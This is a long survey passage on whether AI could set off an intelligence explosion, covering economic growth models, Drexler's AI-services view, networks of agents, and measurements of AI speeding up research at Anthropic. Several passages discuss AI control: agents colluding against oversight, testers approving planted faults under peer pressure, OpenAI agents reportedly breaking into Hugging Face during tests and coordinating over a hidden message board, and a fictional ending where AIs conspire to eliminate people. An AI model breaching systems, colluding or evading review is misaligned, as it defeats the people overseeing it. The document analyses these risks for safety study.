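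The limit assumes that the researchers whose work AI has taken over can't help with the remaining work. If the last ten days consist of interviews, ten times as many interviewers might finish in one day, and the project would be a hundred times as fast. But if the researchers are waiting for a crop to grow, extra people make no difference. Aghion and colleagues include this reassignment in their model. As machines take over research tasks, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on the fewer tasks that remain, which can keep ideas growing exponentially even if the population doesn't grow.

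The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. Economists use the "elasticity of substitution" to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below one, plenty of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another, as extra flour cannot make up for a lack of ovens. If the elasticity is one half and software accounts for 2 per cent of spending, an infinite supply of software would make the economy only about 2 per cent richer. If the infinite supply covered tasks that account for 90 per cent of spending, the economy would become ten times as rich.

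Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Aghion and colleagues traced the idea to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow sectors expand. In one of their simulations, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year until they do almost everything. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

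Sceptics of such an acceleration draw their best evidence from computing. The fastest machine of 2016 performed over a hundred billion times as many operations per second as the Colossus of 1943, yet economic growth did not accelerate and may have slowed. This is a problem for Kurzweil's argument, because his curves mostly track computing. A superintelligence would also face physical limits that more intelligence could not remove, such as the thermodynamic limit on the efficiency of power stations.

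An explosion is still possible with some human work left in it. If the elasticity is exactly one, so that machines can partly make up for missing labour, output can become infinite even when machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that ideas raise output strongly enough. Jones's annotated copy of the chapter marks an error in the last step of the proof and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. Whether the elasticity is just below one or at least one therefore matters a great deal, and it is hard to tell from data on machines that could not yet do most human work.

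### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that such an explosion was near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes the simulation in an early version of his paper. In it, labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital gradually takes a larger share of income, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

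Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compared six predictions of this kind with mainly American data.

| If a singularity were near | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent | It had risen, but slowly |
| Capital goods would become cheap very quickly | Outside computing, prices had fallen slowly |
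| The stock of capital would grow relative to output | It had not |
| Computers and software would dominate the capital stock | Their share had risen, but slowly |
| Wage growth would speed up | It had slowed |

The evidence went against four of the six predictions. For the other two, the trends were in the right direction but too slow. According to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

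The tests are good evidence against the claim that the acceleration was already visible, but weaker evidence about what comes next. With β at 0.5, growth rises only from 5 per cent to 6.7 per cent in the first ten years, and a recession or an oil shock could easily hide that increase. The data also predate the recent advances in AI.

Another problem with the test of capital's share is that it assumes capital can easily replace labour. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital cannot easily do so, and workers still receive two-thirds of income even though machines do nearly all the work. A low capital share might therefore mean either that little automation has happened, or that a great deal has happened and the last human tasks have become very valuable.

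### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently built models to quantify how today's AI could lead to faster economic growth. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investors pay for more computing power, which developers use to train and run more capable AI systems. These systems take over more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest. The full paper also includes the growing research effort needed to sustain progress, and "adjustment costs", the extra expense of building things quickly. Investors in the model choose how much to spend, and they spend more if they expect AI to be profitable, whereas Solomonoff took the budget as given.

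The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised it as a rich framework that links AI to investment. He pointed out that a country can use this year's profits to build more computers but not more workers, so if computers can do the same work, the usual limit that labour places on growth disappears.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an Empiricrafting podcast episode about the model, the two hosts were astonished by one result. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027, compared with a normal rate of around 3 per cent. Users can change the settings, so the figure is more a consequence of one set of assumptions than a forecast, but it suggests that the default assumptions leave out something that slows real economies.

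In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) drew a more favourable lesson from GATE, that rapid growth appears more easily than they had expected. They contrasted estimates like the economist Daron Acemoglu's, that AI will add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years, with claims that the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent every year.

Charles Jones returned to the question with Christopher Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), this time starting from the historical record. They found that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping much, because the other tasks limit total output. The gains come from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly,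 to machines, which improve quickly.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that the numbers may change.

The model then adds a feedback loop in which machines help produce ideas and those ideas make more automation worthwhile. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, output becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up for decades before any explosion, which comes only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that still limit output.

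| Projection | Growth rate | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, AI continues past patterns | 2.5 per cent | 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, the economy becomes like the computer industry | 13 per cent | 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30 per cent | 2040 |
| *GATE*, default scenario | 23 per cent | 2027 |

The third projection comes from a critic, Bayesian Investor, whose *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation happens too late even in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints and people who build AI mostly do not.

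Historical data support the economists as long as AI resembles earlier machines. Tractors took over ploughing but left farmers with many other jobs. The optimists expect AI to learn the other jobs too, and a calibration based on the years since 1950 includes no machine that did so. But for growth to reach 30 per cent, AI would have to do nearly everything, including physical work, and skill at mathematics or programming is not direct evidence that it can.

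In the journal version of his essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones himself calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", even though American growth has been close to 2 per cent for 150 years. He adds in the working paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that weak links may delay the benefits and bring the risks forward. AI could therefore be dangerous even if growth stays slow, because someone who wants to do harm has to break only one link, for instance by using an AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

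### Where to draw the boundary

The same growth equation can describe systems of different sizes. Aghion and colleagues used it for the ideas of a whole economy and, a few pages later, for one unit of AI that works on improving itself, changing only the label from A to "A-cognitive". It could equally describe a laboratory. These uses differ in which inputs are part of the system and so take part in the feedback.

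| Boundary | Inside | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | Its code and what it has learned | Chips, electricity, experiments, money |
| One laboratory | Staff, AI workers and the computers they use | New chips, published research, investment |
| The economy | All of the above, with factories, workers and customers | Natural resources and the laws of physics |

The value of β depends on whether the boundary is drawn around the machine or the whole economy. Suppose an AI rewrites its own code on a fixed set of chips and finds each improvement harder than the last. With the boundary around the machine, β is below 0 and progress slows. But if the owner sells the AI's services, buys better chips with the proceeds and rents some of the machines to a chip designer, the AI's improvements also help it get better hardware. With the boundary around the economy, β might then be above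 0. The reverse can happen too, if an AI improves its own reasoning faster and faster while slow physical work, such as construction, holds back the economy.

Aghion and colleagues handle the second case by separating cognitive tasks from physical ones. If physical tasks are essential, unlimited intelligence may have only a modest direct effect on output. Output would explode only if the AI could also find ways to speed up progress in physical work without limit. The link between thinking and production needs its own equation, which Good did not supply.

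A model of a single machine leaves out trade, wages and ownership. It treats the machine's chips as fixed in quantity or free, although in practice somebody sells them and can raise the price. If a single firm made the only suitable chips, it might take most of the profit from an intelligence explosion without doing any AI research. The single-machine model also leaves out people whose wages fall and people who grow rich because they own shares. Hanson's model was strongest on these questions.

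Measuring growth across the whole economy can hide runaway growth inside a single project. Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year and one project's sales start at $10 billion a year and double every month. After six months, its sales reach $640 billion a year, which is still less than 1 per cent of world output and easy to mistake for ordinary strong growth in the economy. Four months later, they exceed $10 trillion a year. If the project uses its AI only for research and sells nothing, its progress may not appear in the growth figures at all.

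Most growth models have no way to represent such a project. Jones and Tonetti have one "representative firm" assign all the economy's capital and labour to tasks. That firm stands for many competitors that must accept market prices, so none of them can pull ahead. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that economists had neglected both the Singularity and the singleton, although he considered the Singularity still science fiction. Yudkowsky was aware of the difference between modelling a whole economy and modelling a single project, and named his 2013 report after microeconomics, the study of how individual agents invest and compete.

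Some economists do consider differences between firms and countries within the economy. Aghion and colleagues suggested that AI might make inventions so easy to copy that firms would keep them secret rather than patent them, since a patent has to disclose how the invention works. Discoveries would then stay inside the firms that made them, and a model with a single level of technology for everyone would not describe any particular firm. Aghion and colleagues also expected poorer countries to fall further behind if they could not afford the best machines.

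## Drexler and others on improvement spread across many AI systems

Growth models leave out the single machine because they represent only totals. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, had a different reason for leaving it out. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a long report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) quoted Good and found an intelligence explosion plausible. But he rejected the assumption that it would happen inside one system that transforms itself, because he thought this misdescribed how people build AI.

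### AI development as a set of services

Drexler used "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a document or steering a car. The client can be another program. "Comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) would together cover every task people want done, including developing new services. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He avoided the usual term because people who say AGI tend to mean an agent, a system that acts in the world to pursue goals.

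Drexler's case for an intelligence explosion is that if advances in AI can speed up every human task, they can speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. This research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None requires a system that can do all the others, so researchers can automate them one at a time, and each one they automate helps them automate the rest.

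Drexler had some evidence for this, because by 2017 researchers had used machine learning to discover better network designs and better rules for adjusting a network during training. People still had to decide which kinds of design the search would cover, and he expected that to continue for some time. The examples show that automation had begun, but they are weak evidence about how far it would go.

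Drexler also thought that self-modification was usually a poor way to improve software, because a program that learns alone has too little experience. His example was Tesla, which was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million miles and each car drives 10,000 miles a year. A car that learned alone would meet the situation about once a century. A fleet of 100,000 cars would meet it a thousand times a year, and engineers could test the corrected software before any car used it.

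This is a good argument about driving, where useful experience is rare and scattered. It is weaker for a program that can produce its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. The fleet of cars also sends its data to one development centre, where a single organisation makes the improvements.

### One round of improvement

Suppose the aim is to find a cheaper way of training AI models. One round of the work might go as follows.

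| Stage | Separate services | A self-rewriting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | One service suggests 200 changes to the training method | The program looks for a change to its own code |
| Training | Another trains a small model with each change | The program makes an altered copy of itself |
| Testing | A third compares the models, and a fourth looks for errors in the comparison | The program tests the copy |
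| Deploying | A fifth adds the best method to a shared library | The copy replaces the program |
| Next round | Developers use the new method to retrain the proposing service | The new version looks for another change |

If the best change cuts the cost of training by a fifth, the same budget pays for 250 trials in the next round instead of 200. The service that proposes changes may also be better, because its developers could afford to train it for longer. Progress in one round has thus helped the next, though no service has modified its own code.

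In a summary of Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called this recursive technological improvement but not recursive self-improvement, because the services improve basic building blocks that other services then use. That description is accurate if each service counts as a separate system, but if all five services count as one system, that system has improved itself. Drexler would have seen little gain in redrawing the boundary, since the same research tasks have to be done either way.

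Dividing the work among many systems doesn't determine whether there will be an intelligence explosion. If finding the next 20% saving takes 500 trials, improvement will slow whether the work is done by many services or by one self-rewriting program.

The main advantage of separate services is in testing. A program that checks its own successor may repeat its mistakes, whereas an outside tester can use different data and has no part in the design. People can also stop the process between stages, but human review slows it down. If the automated work in a round takes an hour and a person needs a day to approve the result, the round takes 25 hours instead of one.

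Drexler thought developers could avoid most of this delay. He expected basic research to need little supervision, because it produces algorithms and other components that do not affect the outside world until somebody builds them into a product. He thought people should concentrate on guiding the products. But OpenAI's agents were taking part in tests, which are a stage of development, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Research on computers with a possible route to the internet needs closer supervision than Drexler expected.

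The division of labour also leaves open who gets the gains. Drexler found it hard to imagine any one system having more AI ability than the world around it. Yet he accepted that one organisation could get far ahead if progress became very fast and depended on private tools. If that organisation owned all five services in the table, its rivals would face a local explosion even though no single program had caused it.

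### Would anyone still build an agent?

Many of Drexler's critics accept that AI services could come first but doubt they would stay separate. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, broadly agreed that AI services would surpass people in many ways before any single system did. But he expected the services to converge on something like one goal-directed agent, and thought Drexler's model might fit the early years of AI better than the dangerous years.

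Drexler disputed the argument that agents might prevail over services because they are more useful. He replied that customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no such task needs every ability at once. He also argued that any technology that could produce a self-improving agent could more easily speed up ordinary AI development first. By the time anyone could build the agent, services would already be doing most of what people might want from it.

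The reply works best for tasks with a clear end. Running a company for five years is harder to divide, because a decision in March may make sense only to someone who remembers why the company turned down an offer in January. Drexler would give this job to a service that coordinates the others. But a coordinator that remembers everything, plans years ahead and directs a thousand other services is very close to what Ngo meant by an agent. So the disagreement is mostly about how much the coordinator may decide without asking anyone.

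Some buyers would want an agent because its task has no end. Drexler's example is a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, and he admitted that people might well build such systems. A government might also want an agent that could seize power before other countries had prepared their defences, even though services can translate documents and design aircraft just as well.

Drexler argued that the world could prepare for this danger by developing highly capable security services in advance. It could test them against simulated attacks and give them far more resources than any likely attacker, so that they could contain a hostile agent that appeared later. This depends on the defenders having the technology first. If one organisation has pulled ahead in secret, which Drexler accepted was possible, it may be the only one able to build either the agent or the defences.

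An agent might also emerge without anyone intending to build one. Drexler conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might combine in ways that produce goal-seeking behaviour. He expected developers to often run into small cases of this and learn from them.

Drexler also warned against treating every powerful system as if it had a will. The world economy acquires resources and improves its technology, but nobody directs it as a whole. He called such tendencies "tropisms", the word for a plant's growth towards light. The distinction is useful because, when there is no planner, nobody is hiding intentions or preparing for resistance. Such a tendency may still do great damage, and it can be harder to stop because there is no one to negotiate with.

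Drexler expected developers to combine many specialized components, and thought that competition to be efficient would lead them to remove abilities a component did not need. Since 2019 AI companies have moved away from this approach, and they now usually train one large general model and then adapt or instruct it for different tasks. The proposer, the tester and the critic in the table could all be copies of the same model with different instructions. They would still be separate services in Drexler's sense, but they might all miss the same errors.

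### General ability from a network of narrower agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI systems that each lack it. They call this a "patchwork AGI" and credit Drexler with an earlier version of the idea.

Their example is a group of agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the coordinator, asks agent B to find company filings and market news. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results into a report that none of them could produce alone.

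The argument for expecting such networks is mainly economic. Suppose a leading general model costs £1 per task, and a specialised one costs 5p and can do 90 out of every 100 tasks well enough. A company that sends all 100 tasks to the general model pays £100. If it sends only the ten hard tasks to the general model and the rest to the specialised one, it pays £14.50. Companies therefore have a reason to build systems that send each task to the cheapest agent able to do it, and common standards for how agents communicate make this easier.

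Tomašev and colleagues also rely on the uneven abilities of single models. They noted that most models could not handle software tasks that would take a person three hours or more. That limit has since risen quickly. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. If one model can do the whole financial report, splitting the work among four agents is unnecessary, although it might still be cheaper.

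A collection of agents could suddenly become a general intelligence. A new coordinating program might be much better at dividing up problems and choosing which agent should do each part. The network could then do far more than the day before, even though none of the other agents had improved. The network could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a general intelligence, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

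These arguments are based on economics and existing software, and no experiment has shown a network crossing the threshold. They also address only the start of an intelligence explosion. For the explosion itself, the network would have to do AI research and use the results to improve its members or how it coordinates them.

The proposal has clearer consequences for safety. A developer can test one model before releasing it, but nobody may be responsible for testing a network that forms afterwards. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the system. For example, three agents could each pass every test of their own behaviour but together run a fraud, with one collecting the names of a bank's customers, another writing polite letters, and a third setting up payment pages.

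Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in controlled markets, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems. People would check important outputs before they had any effect outside these markets. They also propose tests of individual agents, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. But the economic case for a patchwork depends on cheap, easy connections between agents, and isolation makes those connections slower and less useful, so firms that ignored the rules would have an advantage.

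### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Drexler in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one vast mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They instead expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and intelligence to grow "like a city".

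Part of their argument is historical. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on existing knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one person's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

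These examples make a good case that human intelligence is largely collective. It is less clear that machines must develop the same way, since developers can, within limits, enlarge an AI or copy what it has learned, which nobody could do with a brain.

Evans and colleagues also base their argument on their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chains often read like a conversation between speakers with different views who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the pattern more common.

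That is evidence that argument helps reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model, which has one owner and gives one answer. The experiment therefore fits Yudkowsky's later view that one large AI could contain everything a society does as well as it fits a future of many cooperating systems.

Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and recombine the results. They conclude that the intelligence explosion "is already here", but they use the term much more loosely than Good did. Most of the essay's examples are of agents dividing up a problem, which may solve it faster without making any later agent more capable.

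They advise designing institutions for agents as well as the agents themselves. A court works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury have rules that apply to whoever fills them. Similarly, a labour ministry's AI might audit a company's hiring system, but the auditor would have to be actually independent of that system.

### When many systems count as one

Good had called it a matter of definition whether closely linked machines were one or several. Drexler thought the difference was real, because someone who deals with several agents can ask one about another or take the question to a competitor. Treating them all as one agent assumes that this choice does not exist.

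Spreading improvement across many AI systems may not keep them independent in practice if they collude. Drexler thought collusion would be easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. He thought it would be harder among many different systems that make single decisions, keep no memory of earlier ones and know little about their circumstances, and also harder if one honest system could stop the plan from working.

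Tomašev and colleagues list some of the same features as strengths. They point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would reduce conflict between them, and that fast communication would help them coordinate. The features that help a group of agents do research may therefore also make it bad at policing itself.

A developer could estimate how much similarity among reviewers matters by planting faults in designs and recording which reviewers find them. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a dangerous design one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times. If they are copies with identical blind spots, all five will miss it one time in ten, so they are no better than one reviewer. If all five miss it one time in a thousand, they are worth about three independent reviewers.

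Other questions need other tests.

| Feature | Practical test | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | How soon can the other systems use a discovery made by one of them? | Whether they improve as one |
| Common ownership | Who can switch them all off, and who receives the profits? | Whether they compete as one |
| Shared goals | Does a system give up an advantage of its own to help the others? | Whether they are likely to act together |
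| Ability to refuse | Can one system stop an action that the others support? | Whether they hold power as one |

AI systems can learn together even if they have different owners. If fifty competing firms' research agents add every discovery to a public library within an hour, the agents improve almost as one system. If a single firm runs a million agents that can't share discoveries, each agent learns separately, and the firm might get less research from them than a rival with a tenth as many agents that share what they find.

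Ownership is the easiest feature to check, but it predicts behaviour poorly. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but someone who read only its test plan would have counted them as separate systems and missed the message board that linked them.

Shared goals are harder to establish, because systems can cooperate for different reasons. Two trading agents may help each other for months while both profit, then stop as soon as one can gain by cheating. A test for shared goals would have to give them a convincing chance to do so. Even agents with the same goal may fail to act as one if they cannot communicate, just as two rescue teams may both search one valley and leave the next unsearched.

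A system's ability to refuse probably matters most for control. A tester might reject a planted fault when it works alone but approve it after learning that four other systems have approved it. Developers would need to test both conditions, and repeat the tests whenever they updated the model. They would also need to check whether the other systems can replace a tester that refuses and carry on, since its refusal would then have no effect.

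## AI laboratories that automate their own research

A single company can own thousands of AI agents, so the company is often the natural unit in which to look for an intelligence explosion. An AI laboratory combines researchers, many copies of a model, and the computers that run the copies, test their ideas and train the next model. If the next model makes the laboratory better at research, that improvement helps the laboratory build the model after it, even though no program has rewritten its own code.

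*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at this level, as an "AI–R&D system" rather than an isolated agent. The outcome depends on how much a better model raises research productivity, how long the laboratory waits for that benefit, and how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The length of the wait can matter as much as the size of the productivity gain. Suppose two laboratories each become 20 per cent more productive with every new model. If one gives its researchers a new model every two months and the other once a year, then after a year the first is about three times as productive as at the start and the second 1.2 times.

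### When software progress can sustain itself

Eth and Davidson (2025) asked in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* whether AI systems that do the research on AI software could start a runaway loop without more chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more of these systems, which find further improvements, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

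When AI does the research, progress speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Suppose the last doubling took a year, and the laboratory's chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling needs 50 per cent more work than the last, the next takes nine months and the one after that less than seven, and all the doublings still to come fit into three years. If each needs three times the work of the last, the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27.

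Researchers usually express this condition as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if that number is above one. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past research on algorithms suggest that it could be below one, but that there is a good chance it is higher. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one was possible.

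These estimates come from a period when laboratories were also buying far more chips. If the chips produced some of the progress attributed to researchers, the true ratio is lower.

Eth and Davidson considered two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the large amount of computing power often needed to test a new idea. In a summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, they reply that training runs and experiments could both get steadily faster, because better algorithms have made them more efficient in the past.

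That answer is only partly satisfactory, because a laboratory has to divide any gain in efficiency between faster training and better models. If training becomes four times as efficient, the laboratory can finish a three-month run in about three weeks, or it can train for the full three months and get a better model.

Experiments may be the harder problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers would have to share the computing power available for experiments. They could use less of it by testing ideas on small models, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. Tests on small models could therefore miss ideas that only work at full size.

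### Software, chips and factories

A feedback loop that includes hardware might accelerate even if software research alone cannot. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish explosions by what AI has to improve. A software explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. They expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. The software loop is also the fastest, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

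"Three Types of Intelligence Explosion" (2025) argues that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would probably spread it across many countries and industries. This is plausible because a laboratory can improve software on chips it already has without telling anybody, but to build a factory it needs land, equipment and materials from others, who can ask for a share of the gains.

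But if the software loop takes off first, one company may be far ahead before the wider loops begin, and its suppliers will have to bargain with a much more powerful customer. If the software loop stalls, no company gets that advantage, and the owners of chip designs and factories have a better chance of sharing in any later gains.

Revenue can also create a feedback loop inside one firm. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips to build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this obviously happens already, and that it could speed up AI progress even if the wider economy hardly changed.

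### The laboratory in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of such a laboratory is the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a company called OpenBrain uses each version of its model to help build the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each of which thinks about fifty times as fast as a person. Together the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but algorithmic progress is only about fifty times as fast as it would be without AI, because the copies have to share the computers they need for experiments.

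OpenBrain's lead is not secure, because China steals one of its earlier models and stays within months of the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and design a common successor. Good had hoped that a merger of American and Russian oracles would prevent conflict, but in this ending the machines use their agreement to get rid of people.

Readers can check a scenario's dates against what happens, though a scenario is not evidence that the events it describes will occur. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the actual acceleration of AI R&D was several months ahead of the scenario's.

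### How much of the research Claude does

Most of the public measurements concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also found that people could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

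Anthropic also tested Claude on parts of the research process.

| Task | Claude's result | Comparison | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the code that trains a small model | About 52 times as fast in April 2026 | About 3 times for the Claude model of May 2025; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | The result depends on how inefficient the code was at the start |
| Find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work | Two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
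| Choose the next step in an investigation | Better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of 129 cases | 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025 | Anthropic picked cases in which the researcher had gone off course; where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time |

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that a large gap remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It argued that AI progress would accelerate even if Claude never closed that gap, because most progress is incremental and people could choose the directions while Claude did the rest. This would make research faster, but the gains compound only if each new model also takes over more of the remaining work or does its share better. Once staff only choose directions, they have little other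 work left to hand over.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026. The index rates work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

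About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That number, like the 26 per cent, measures how much AI takes part in research rather than how much faster the research goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and barely change the pace if all the slow steps were in the other three-quarters.

### How much faster Anthropic has become

To measure the pace of development directly, researchers from METR, an outside group, studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5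 to 2.8.

After considering other evidence, METR estimated the speed-up at about two, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It ruled out faster growth in training computers as the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, then without help from its AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

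The comparison is between a whole laboratory's current pace and its earlier pace, so it avoids the gap in Good's argument between one designer and the whole profession, and it does not require an estimate of how many people Claude is equivalent to.

The result has other weaknesses. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the period before. The 80 per cent figure is also hard for outsiders to judge, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

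Attributing faster progress to AI requires good evidence, because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before for other reasons. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. At that time, Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

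In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The figures of 12 and 1.9 can both be right, since faster researchers still wait for experiments, but people disagree about how large the difference should be.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had estimated that progress would double only if its staff became roughly ten times more productive than they already were. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research took this to mean a factor of about 40 and thought it far too high. It guessed that overall progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast, and calculated that the corresponding figure was around eight in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. METR's findings fit these lower figures better. Progress had nearly doubled,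 mostly because of AI, although even the staff's own estimates of their productivity gain were far below 40. If the staff overestimated, as people in such surveys often do, Anthropic's figure was even further off.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

These numbers matter for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company has set a threshold, which is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

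Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold of a sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. It reported the same in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which gives the model's test results, though Mowshowitz notes that the company's estimate of the acceleration was at least 1.5-fold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

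In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it.

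An estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to settle the question. The answer can also depend on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped, so if METR's earlier period was unusually slow, the relevant speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

A laboratory can double its pace and then stay there. Cunningham and colleagues put AI research below the threshold at which it would keep speeding up without more people or computing power. Their rough calculation has these steps:

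1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. On these figures, research effort has to rise in step with efficiency to keep progress at the same pace.
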